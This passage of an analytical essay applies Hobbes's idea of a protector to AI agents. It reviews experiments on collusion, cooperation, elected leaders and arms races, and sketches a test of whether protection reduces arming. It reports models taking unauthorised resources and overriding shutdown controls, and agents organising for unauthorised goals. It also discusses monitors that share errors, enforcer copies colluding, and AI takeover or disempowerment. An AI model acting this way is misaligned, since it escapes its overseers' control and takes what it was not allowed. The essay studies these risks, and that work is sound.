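The written ban made no reliable difference to collusion, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with it (a score of 3.6) than without it (2.9). Enforcement reduced collusion for all six combinations of models, but not simply by deterring the agents from the start. The program that imposed the penalties issued 427 fines in 90 markets, nearly five per market, and only 9 markets had no penalty or warning.

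The main weakness is that the enforcers and the researchers measured almost the same thing. The program penalised firms for specialising in one product and for holding a large share of its sales, and the researchers calculated the collusion score from specialisation and market shares. A firm could therefore lower its score by making a few more units of its rival's product, even if buyers paid nearly as much as before. The lower profits suggest that competition increased, but fines reduce profits too, so the prices buyers paid would be a better test.

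The experimenters imposed this authority, which punished the firms but did not protect them. The experiment is good evidence that penalties can change the behaviour of self-interested agents who have not accepted the authority. It is much weaker evidence about power-seeking for security, because the firms could not attack each other and had no need of a protector. The failure of the written ban also doesn't show whether trained deference would work, because a sentence in an agent's instructions is a much weaker influence than months of training, and these instructions also told the agents to maximise profit.

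### Joining a group that can punish

Agents in the market experiment could not decline the authority, but those in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) could. Seven agents running on the same model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. At the start of each round, each agent joined one of two groups. In one group, members could pay a token to take three tokens from another member or to give another member one. The other group had no punishments or rewards.

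Each agent then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to its group's fund. The experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.6 and shared it equally, so a selfish agent in a full group would contribute nothing, as in the game the Ugandan farmers played.

| Model | Choices to join the punishing group | Average contribution (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 14.3 |
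| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.9% | 14.9 |
| o3-mini (medium reasoning) | 100% | 11.1 |
| o1-preview | 47.6% | 9.2 |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 |
| People in a 2006 experiment | 92.9% (last rounds) | 18.3 |

The title refers to the three o-series models in the table, which reason at length before they answer. They contributed less than the others, and o1-mini wrote in its reasoning that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. These results seem discouraging for a protector of capable agents, but it would be rash to apply them to the much stronger models of late 2026. The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, most results come from five runs, and the o1-preview result comes from one.

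The agents also may not have accepted much authority when they joined. People in the 2006 experiment punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave. Every model rewarded more often than it punished, and GPT-4o agents did not punish at all. An agent submits to very little authority by joining a group where nobody punishes. Joining also did not guarantee cooperation. The o3-mini agents always joined but contributed little more than half their tokens, while GPT-4o-mini agents joined far less often and contributed more.

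Some models may learn little from what other players do. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had groups of four agents, using openly available models from the Qwen 2.5 family, play a public goods game for ten rounds. The agents' contributions stayed level or grew, whereas people's contributions shrink from round to round in this game.

Teo concludes that these models settle on a strategy that fits the type of game and keep to it, without revising their beliefs about the other players. If agents in general behaved like this, the exchange of obedience for protection could hardly work among them. A protector earns trust by keeping its promises, but agents that didn't update their beliefs would stay just as heavily armed whatever its record. However, the largest model in the study had 32 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

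Neither experiment had a central authority that could protect anyone or that agents could elect, so neither can show whether AI agents, like the Ugandan farmers, would cooperate more under a monitor they had chosen.

### Competition for control over work

Zhang and Shang let agents elect an authority. They built 24 separate worlds, each with six agents running on GPT or DeepSeek models, and let each world run for up to 25 days. An agent began with 38 units of energy, lost 3 units a day plus a small amount each time it used its model, and dropped out when it had none left. It could earn more only by solving one of the three cybersecurity puzzles offered each day, worth 14, 22 or 34 units. Agents could also send messages, give each other energy and stand for office.

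The main comparison covered 12 of these worlds. In six, the winner of the election decided who could work on the puzzles. In the other six, the agents held the same elections, but the winner had no power and the software assigned the work at random. Energy was scarce in both conditions. The average agent lasted about 11 days.

Leaders who controlled the work gave more of it to themselves. An index of inequality that combines access to work with energy holdings rose by 0.085, on a scale from 0 to 1. But under these leaders, work also went unassigned on fewer days, and the longest time any agent went without work was 1.5 days shorter.

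Where leaders controlled work, candidates could also offer jobs in exchange for votes. The agents recorded ten promises of work in those worlds, and three completed trades of a vote for a job. They recorded neither where the leader was a figurehead. One winner told an agent, "You were the one I cut," admitting that it had broken such a promise.

In four further worlds, Zhang and Shang let agents carry on even if their energy ran out. These agents made only one gift or loan of energy, compared with 41 in the matching worlds. But they still competed for control over access to tasks, with 36 promises of work and 89 contested elections. This is what one would expect of task-driven power-seeking, which protection doesn't remove. The evidence is weak, however, because there were only four worlds, the agents were never in danger from each other, and the experimenters gave the agents little to compete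 over besides elections.

The elected leader supplied jobs rather than security, so the experiment doesn't test protection. It does suggest that AI agents could compete for the authority set over them. For example, if a marketplace operator let agents vote on who restores hijacked accounts first, the agents would have a reason to bargain over those votes.

### Conflict without a protector

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) studied how language models behave when nobody keeps the peace. Copies of GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini played a simple version of the security dilemma. In each period, every agent chose to attack or do nothing, and the game ended as soon as anyone attacked. An agent did best if it attacked a peaceful opponent and worst if it stayed peaceful while the other attacked. Both did better under mutual peace than under mutual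 attack.

| Condition (80 games each) | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of periods | 65.0% |
| Three agents | 81.3% |
| Two agents who know there are ten periods | 100% |
| Two agents who can send public messages | 42.5% |

Waltz thought a world with several great powers was more dangerous than a world with two, and war was more common in groups of three agents than in groups of two. Some increase is to be expected, because a third agent adds another possible attacker. If every agent attacked independently and equally often, a war rate of 65 per cent with two agents would imply about 79 per cent with three. But in about half of the wars between two agents, both attacked at once, roughly twice as often as independence would imply. The additional attacker therefore probably explains only some of the increase.

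Wars between two agents who did not know how long the game would last nearly always began in the opening period, before either had seen the other act. The agents may have struck first because they could not be sure of their opponent's intentions, but the result fits equally well with models recognising a textbook dilemma and giving the textbook answer. Non-binding messages reduced the number of wars by about a third, so talk alone could provide some of the reassurance that a protector might offer.

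These agents could attack but not build up arms. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which agents could do so. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues let language models run eight simulated nations. Arms races soon developed, even from neutral starting conditions, and all five models tested escalated in some way although peaceful options were available. However, the models were playing governments, and history books describe many governments that arm, so they might behave differently in a job such as booking freight.

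Side by side, the experiments leave an obvious gap:

| Experiment | How the authority arose | What it gave the agents | Could agents arm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Majority vote | Complete protection and a bonus | No |
| Dai and colleagues | Force | A promise of protection against outsiders | No |
| Pierucci and colleagues | Imposed | Penalties, and ways to regain good standing | No |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Agents chose to join | Punishments and rewards from other members | No |
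| Zhang and Shang | Election | Access to work | No |
| Chupilkin | No authority | – | No |
| Rivera and colleagues | None reported | – | Yes |

No published experiment seems to have compared how AI agents behave in an arms race when they have a protector and when they don't, so the claim that protection would make them arm less has not been tested directly.

### The missing test

The arming model could serve as the design for an experiment. Ten agents, each working for a different simulated owner, would receive 100 credits a round and divide them between production and arms. The experimenters would divide the exposed output among the agents in proportion to their arms, as in the model, so the theory would give a prediction for every condition.

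At a minimum, the test needs one condition without a protector and one with a protector that reliably keeps 80 per cent of each agent's output safe. The model predicts that each agent will hold 90 units of arms without the protector and 18 with it. If the protector kept its promise only half the time, and the agents learned this from experience, each should hold 54.

The test also has to separate protection from punishment. Suppose an authority protects nobody but charges each agent a fine of *f* credits for every unit of arms. Each agent would then choose

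$$x = \frac{100\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)}{1+f}$$

With ten agents and a fine of 4 credits, this also comes to 18 units, so the fines would limit arms as much as protection does. But each agent would pay 72 credits in fines and have 10 left to consume, no more than it had under anarchy.

The two authorities would look different in rounds when the agents knew that nobody could see or fine them. Protected agents would still have little reason to arm, while agents that had held back only because of fines should go back to 90 units:

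| Condition | Arms when watched | Arms when unwatched |
|---|---|---|
| No authority | 90 | 90 |
| Reliable protection | 18 | 18 |
| Protection that holds half the time | 54 | 54 |
| Fines without protection | 18 | 90 |

Another condition should include an authority that orders agents to hold no more than 18 units but neither protects nor punishes them. If agents obeyed it as readily as they obey one that protects them, their obedience would probably come from their training.

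Testing legitimacy would require an order that goes against the agents' interests. The reliable protector could limit each agent to 10 units of arms. If the other nine obeyed, an unwatched agent could gain about 12 credits by secretly raising its arms to 44. Some groups would elect their protector and others would get one at random, as in Uganda. If agents cheated less under an elected protector than under a random one that protected them equally well, the election itself would have caused the difference.

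This effect would probably be much smaller than the effect of protection, and harder to detect. Suppose the average amount of arms varies between groups in the same condition with a standard deviation of 20 units. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a difference of *d* units takes about 16 × (20/*d*)² groups in each condition. A handful of groups per condition would be enough to detect a fall from 90 units to 18, but detecting a difference of 10 units would take 64. With six groups per condition, as in Zhang and Shang's main comparison, an experiment would reliably detect only differences of about 33 units or more.

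Another version of the test should let agents buy servers that can both speed up production and fend off attacks. The experimenters would then record total holdings as well as arms, since protected agents might keep all their servers and simply use them for production.

Several precautions would make the results easier to interpret. Agents in every condition should be able to send the same messages, since talk alone can reduce conflict. The instructions should avoid words such as "sovereign" and "protection", and should not tell agents to be suspicious or proud. Some groups should face a protector that collects its levy and never helps. Agents that trusted it to the end would not have learned from its record. The experimenters should also switch off a reliable protector without warning halfway through, to see whether the agents rearm as several states have done.

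Törnberg wants such experiments to measure both what each population of agents achieves and whether it stays within the purposes people set for it. An arming test would need both measures, because ten well-protected agents might stop arming against one another and start working together against their owners' wishes. The experimenters would also have to isolate the agents carefully. In OpenAI's security tests in July 2026, agents meant to work separately organised themselves to pursue unauthorised goals.

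## Where AI agents differ from states, and the danger from the authority itself

Even if ten agents in a laboratory disarmed once they had a reliable protector, the same arrangement could fail elsewhere, because AI agents differ from states in ways that matter to a protector. They can copy themselves, they may run on the same model as the programs that police them, and some may grow much stronger within months. A protector strong enough to handle these problems could itself become the main danger.

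### Power that helps with a task

The arming model treats a unit of power as useful only for fighting, but a server can help an agent resist an attack one day and speed up its work the next. Suppose each unit of power brings an agent *b* units of extra value on its task, which rivals can't seize. If a protector makes a share *s* of output safe, agent *i* receives

$$U_i = s(100 - x_i) + (1-s)\,\frac{x_i}{X}\,(100n - X) + b\,x_i$$

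As long as *b* is below 1, the same steps as before give

$$x = \frac{100\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)(1-s)}{1-b}$$

up to a ceiling of 100, since no agent has more than that to spend. Under perfect protection (*s* = 1), nobody can seize anything, and the agent receives

$$U_i = 100 + (b-1)\,x_i$$

The agent gives up one unit of output for each unit of power it acquires, and gains *b* in return. It acquires nothing if *b* is below 1 and all it can if *b* is above 1. In the second case, it would do the same even if it were the only agent.

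| Task gain per unit of power (*b*) | No protection | 80% of output safe | Perfect protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 18 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 36 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The table shows how much power each of ten agents would hold. When *b* is 0.9, a protector that secures 80 per cent of output does not get the agents to give up any servers, because they want the servers almost enough for their work alone, and even a little remaining danger is enough to make them keep them all. The protector would have to secure about 89 per cent before they gave up any.

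An authority that wants agents to hold less power therefore needs to limit how much they acquire as well as protect them. If *b* is 1.5, a cap of 30 units would cut what each perfectly protected agent receives from 150 to 115. This is a real loss, because the agent was putting the servers to good use. A cap makes sense only where large holdings endanger others, a danger that *b* does not include.

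Current models sometimes take unauthorized resources even when no rival threatens them. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven computer tasks, each with an approved procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, an agent had to keep a cloud service within its budget and could take credits from another team without permission. Overall, the models took shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs. They did so in 4 of 210 runs when the shortcut was forbidden and the approved route was open, and in 37 of 210 when the approved route was blocked. When the shortcut was allowed, they took it 7.6 percentage points less often if it didn't help with the task. Some shortcuts overrode shutdown controls instead of gaining resources. Protection from other agents would not have removed the reason for either kind.

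Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases. In a follow-up with the approved route blocked, they took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. This fell to 4 of 18 when Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues gave them an approved way to report that they were stuck, and a reminder of the policy worked equally well. The samples are small, but the results suggest that an institution should give agents a way to report problems before it starts fining them.

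An AI agent's motive to seek power also isn't fixed. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested one small model with 76 questions at 16 stages of its training. The share of answers that included reasoning about things like how to evade shutdown was 25.0 per cent before reinforcement learning, peaked at 46.1 per cent early in it, and ended at 11.8 per cent. This counts against the idea that training a model to achieve goals must make it seek power. But the test measured what the model wrote rather than what it did, and near the peak two AI judges agreed on only 55 per cent of the answers.

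The best reply in favour of protection is that it makes limits easier to impose. An unprotected agent can't safely obey a cap, and if it stockpiles servers, its owner can claim self-defence and may be right. If everyone knows the protector is reliable, that excuse is no longer convincing, and inspectors could treat a large stockpile as a sign that the agent wants power for something other than self-defence.

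### Agents that can change their names

A state that breaks an agreement still has the same territory and people afterwards, and usually the same debts, whereas an AI agent can be deleted and brought back under another name. Törnberg warns that copying, replacing or renaming agents makes reputation a weaker constraint and obligations and sanctions harder to enforce. Agents can also create further agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that a company must register a subsidiary, but nobody has to register these new agents or record on whose authority they act. The person legally responsible for an agent may not know that it exists.

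As in the governance graph, an agent that gains 10 credits by hoarding machines and gets caught half the time is deterred only by a penalty of more than 20. But if the agent can abandon its identity and start a new one for 2 credits, no penalty can cost it more than 2, so hoarding is still profitable. A deposit of 25 credits, which the owner loses if the agent disappears, would restore the deterrent. It would also burden honest owners, since someone who wanted 17 copies of an agent for an afternoon's work would have to lock up 425 credits.

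Copying would also spoil elections. If ten agents chose their protector by majority vote, one that copied itself nine times could outvote the other nine. To prevent this, the votes would have to belong to the agents' owners.

The usual answer to all these problems is to hold an identifiable operator responsible, as Törnberg proposes. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, agree that the law must tie every agent to a person, but they think this isn't enough. They compare it to a legal system that could punish Walmart for an employee's murderous rampage but couldn't punish the employee. Owners may be abroad, bankrupt or dead, and even a careful owner can't foresee or watch everything an agent does, so the law also needs a way to deter the agent itself.

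To deter an agent, a court has to know which other agents share its goals. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a town where Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. But if both are happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes. The court should treat the twins as two people in the first case and as one in the second. Copies of an AI model could fit either description, and a court would find it hard to tell which.

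As a solution, Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, which people own and AIs run. It could own property and be sued, and its actions would be legally valid only if they carried its digital certificate. The AIs in charge would have good reason to share the certificate only with AIs that had the same goals, because a bad choice could lose the company its money and computing power. Companies that chose badly would tend to go bankrupt, leaving those whose members pursued a consistent set of goals. This is plausible in the long run, but in the meantime the customers and creditors of badly run companies would pay for their mistakes. Arbel and colleagues don't expect enough owners to adopt the scheme voluntarily, so they suggest requiring it for things AIs can't easily get without permission, such as access to American markets or computing power.

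Offering protection in exchange for obedience could give AI agents a reason to keep one identity. A protector can restore a hijacked account only if it knows whose account it was, so an agent that keeps changing its name loses protection each time. This reason is weak for any agent that doesn't expect to need help.

Agents may also have less to fear than states because, unlike states, they can keep backup copies of themselves. An agent with backups in five places loses little when a rival destroys one of them, provided the copies share its goals. If agents are less afraid to begin with, an authority's protection will do less to reduce their arming.

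### Enforcers that run on the same model

Suppose the protector uses two AI monitors, each of which misses 10 per cent of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, both miss an attack 1 per cent of the time. In general, if *p* is the chance that each monitor makes a mistake and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, both are wrong with probability

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested 15 models from five families on the same claims and found an average correlation of 0.25 between their errors. If the monitors' errors were equally correlated, 3.25 per cent of attacks would get past both, more than three times as many as the protector might expect. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity were more accurate, but their errors were no more independent, with a correlation of 0.28.

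Better models may not solve this. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model acting as judge overrates the accuracy of weaker models, because it marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same one. The effect was strongest for models from the same company or family. A monitor could therefore be too lenient with related models without intending to help them.

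Deliberate collusion would be worse. If an enforcer and the agent it polices are copies with the same goals, neither minds which of them succeeds, so the enforcer has no reason to report anything. Police officers sometimes protect their friends too, but a state and its protector are never copies of each other.

One precaution is to choose monitors from different developers, although the finding about capable models suggests that even these may fail together. It may be better to use AI judgment as little as possible. A simple program can count an agent's spare machines, and people can check a random sample of the harder cases.

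Similarity could also bring peace without any protector. Suppose the ten agents in the original arming model are copies of one AI model, and each knows that the others will choose exactly as it does. Whatever amount of arms *x* they choose, each ends up with 100 − *x*, so they all choose no arms. A single agent that reasons differently would break this arrangement, because it could take the whole pool with one unit of arms. The similarity that lets the copies cooperate so easily with each other would also make it easy for them to cooperate against people.

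### Agents that outgrow their protector

A protector state ten times as strong as its subordinate can usually expect to stay ahead for decades. If the subordinate's relative power grows 3 per cent a year, it needs nearly 80 years to catch up. AI can improve much faster. In a 2025 essay for SIPRI, Vincent Boulanin and colleagues cited an estimate that the length of software tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. Anything that doubles at that rate grows tenfold in about two years. Task length is a poor guide to who would win a fight, but a protector could hardly count on a lasting lead over AI agents.

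If an agent expects to become stronger than its protector, the bargain can fail before that happens. The agent has a reason to obey only until it is stronger, and the protector has a reason to weaken the agent before then, even if the agent has done nothing wrong. If it did, the other agents would learn that obedience doesn't keep them safe.

However, unlike a country, an agent mostly becomes stronger when somebody gives it a better model or more computers. The protector can often buy the same ones, and it could also require owners to give notice of upgrades. The worst case is probably an agent whose owner has a much better model and keeps it secret, or one that gathers computers without anyone noticing. Limits on acquisition would help with the second case but not the first.

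### Owners who still compete

Peace among agents does not guarantee peace among their owners. The SIPRI essay describes a hypothetical case in which two states use agents to attack and defend computer networks. The attacking agents learn that more aggressive attacks work better, the defending agents learn that striking back works better than waiting, and they escalate a conflict that neither government wanted. The essay adds that no framework requires or enables AI companies to test how their agents behave with those of other companies. It proposes neutral testing sites and shared norms, a "social contract" for agents.

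In the arming model, order within each company reduces arming, but competition between companies continues unless a single owner controls all the agents. Suppose *k* equally large companies own the ten agents, and each keeps perfect order among its own, so that its agents arm only against those of other companies. The companies then behave like *k* large agents, and the formula for unprotected agents applies with *k* in place of *n*. With two owners, each agent still holds 50 units, compared with 90 when all ten agents have different owners.

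National courts and police could protect companies from each other. Governments have no such protector, and each may be tempted to end the race by winning it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that winning would be self-defeating. If the United States built a superintelligence first, whoever controlled it would gain an overwhelming advantage over Americans as well as foreigners, and liberal democracy would probably not survive. This argument is speculative, but the danger it describes is easy to overlook when a single winner looks like the way to peace.

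### Locke's objection to Hobbes

John Locke made the classic objection to a single protector in his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689). He wrote that people who escape the state of nature by submitting to an absolute ruler are like people who take care to avoid polecats and foxes but feel safe with a lion. He thought it worse to face one ruler who commands 100,000 men than 100,000 separate individuals, because the individuals have no common plan and one can resist them one at a time.

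A protector can become the greatest threat to those it protects, as the Soviet Union did to its subordinates. Hobbes would answer that any ruler is better than none. The arming model supports him up to a point, because ten agents are better off giving a protector nearly all the benefits of peace than returning to anarchy. But the model assumes that the protector takes only the levy.

A protector can also exploit people without robbing them, by making sure they still need it. In *Cyber security and the Leviathan* (2022), Da Silva points out that Hobbes's ruler benefits when subjects continue to feel threatened, because otherwise they have nothing to gain by obeying. In the model, a perfect protector could charge each of ten agents up to 90 units if they were defenceless on their own, but at most 18 if ordinary security software already kept 80 per cent of their output safe. A company that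 sold protection to AI agents would therefore have a reason to oppose better security software, or at least to be slow in providing it. One remedy would be to have someone else supply the software and to cut the protector's fee after every successful attack.

### What it costs to restrain a protector

Dividing authority is an old safeguard against its abuse. Suppose three separate bodies must all agree before an agent can be suspended. Each has a 10 per cent chance of supporting an abusive suspension and a 10 per cent chance of failing to support a justified one. If they make these mistakes independently, they approve an abusive suspension 0.1 per cent of the time but fail to approve a justified one 27 per cent of the time. If two votes out of three are enough, both figures are 2.8 per cent, as for the appeal panel described earlier. Majority rule looks like the better choice, provided the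 three bodies don't all rely on the same AI model.

Dividing authority also slows decisions, which matters when an attack takes seconds. A sensible compromise would let any one body freeze an agent immediately, but the freeze would end after an hour unless a second body confirmed it. An attacker could then do little damage before the freeze, and an official who abused the power could freeze an agent for only an hour without the second body's agreement.

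Appeals can correct individual mistakes, but agents can write appeals far faster than people can read them. The protector could charge a fee and refund it to those who win, which would deter frivolous appeals but also some honest owners who are poor. It could also have an AI hear the appeals, but the AI might repeat the original error. An appeal is useless if the protector can ignore the ruling, so the owners might pay their levies into an account controlled by the appeal court, which would release the money only while the protector obeys its rulings.

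The right to leave restrains a protector because an agent with an alternative will not pay an excessive levy. But this right can easily be too broad. In the earlier example, an agent that could leave alone and live by raiding its neighbours would refuse any levy above about 26 units, while protecting ten agents cost 35 units per agent. If agents could leave on those terms, the protector couldn't cover its costs. An agent that leaves would therefore have to come off the network rather than stay on it and rearm.

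Agents could also leave for a rival protector. This should bring the price of protection down towards its cost, but that cost would rise. At the costs assumed earlier, two protectors with five agents each would spend 65 units per agent instead of 35. The protectors might also arm against each other, as rival companies would.

Rival protectors may even attract customers by being lax, such as by promising a higher cap on spare machines. Arbel and colleagues discuss the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki's similar worry that businesses run by algorithms would move to wherever the law was weakest. Da Silva notes that multinational companies already answer to no single sovereign and can influence the rules differently in each country. Common minimum rules would stop protectors from competing by being lax, but enforcing them would require a protector of protectors. It could be fairly weak, with power over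 the caps and little else.

### When people hold the authority

Even brutal dictators have traditionally needed soldiers to put down uprisings and officials to run the state, so they have had to keep enough of them loyal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that AI could end this dependence. If armies and bureaucracies consisted of AIs that obeyed the ruler, people could no longer restrain the ruler by refusing to cooperate. AI armies could also make coups easier, because a plotter might take them over through a hidden backdoor.

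The same applies on a smaller scale to a company that protects AI agents. If its human staff were ordered to rob the customers, some would probably refuse or tell a journalist, but obedient AI staff might do neither. The company could require two employees to approve every large confiscation, but this would slow enforcement in the biggest cases. It could also train its AIs to refuse unlawful orders, but they would then have to judge what was lawful, which shifts some of the authority from the people to the AIs.

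### When AIs hold the authority

An AI protector would be fast enough to stop an attack in progress. Auditors could also test a copy of it on thousands of invented cases before it took office, which is impossible with a president. But people might find it hard to remove, and they could gradually lose the ability to judge its actions. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how a state run largely by AI might stop serving its citizens. AIs might write laws that people could not understand without an AI to explain them. If AIs also did most of the work, the state would no longer depend on its citizens and might come to treat them as a nuisance.

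This could happen without a rebellion, through steps that each look like an improvement, such as a faster court or a more thorough inspector. The AI agents under the authority might accept it completely because it protects them well, while the people affected had no say. The human control over the authority's purposes that Törnberg insists on would therefore need some practical backing. For example, the authority's powers could expire every year unless a human assembly renewed them. The assembly would need its own investigators, because renewal would be a weak check if it depended on AI-written summaries of the authority's record. It would also have to be able to run the network without the authority for a while, or it could never realistically refuse renewal.

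### Central control or dispersed power

People who favour central control emphasise how cheap destruction may become. Suppose 100 organisations each have an AI that could cause a catastrophe, and each has a 1 per cent chance of misusing it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

With a single holder, the yearly risk is 1 per cent. Those who favour dispersed power reply that when one of many holders misuses its AI, the others can stop it, whereas nobody can stop a sole holder. If the others stop 99 of every 100 attempts, the yearly risk with 100 holders is also about 1 per cent. A sole holder may well behave worse, too, because it has nobody to fear. If its yearly chance of misuse is 10 per cent, dispersed power is safer as long as the others stop about nine attempts in ten.

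Much of the disagreement is thus about whether defenders can keep up with attackers and how much unchecked power corrupts. The answer may differ from one danger to another. Dispersed power is fairly safe when the danger is a hijacked account, because neighbours can often repair the damage. The case for central control is much stronger for the few capabilities that would make an engineered disease possible, because its release can't be undone. Irreversible harm also makes it more important who the central controller is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrated nor widespread access is automatically safe, and that the result depends on whether people can hold those with power to account and contest their decisions.

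In *The Narrow Corridor*, Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty survives only where state and society are both strong and keep each other in check. They call such a state a "Shackled Leviathan", as opposed to a despotic state that dominates society or an absent one that can't keep order. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) used language models to score state and society in twelve countries over time. India ended with high scores for both society (8.0) and the state (8.5), after its society had gradually caught up with a strong colonial state. In China, the state became dominant after 1949, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo ended with about 3.2 on both scores. These results match the book, but they only weakly confirm it, because the models were probably trained on the book or reviews of it.

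Still, the idea is useful for deciding how much power to give a protector of AI agents. The protector could be quite strong if the owners, courts and investigators who watch it were strong too and grew stronger as it did. If it doubled the number of agents it could monitor or shut down while its auditors had the same staff and tools, it would become harder to restrain, even if it had kept every promise.
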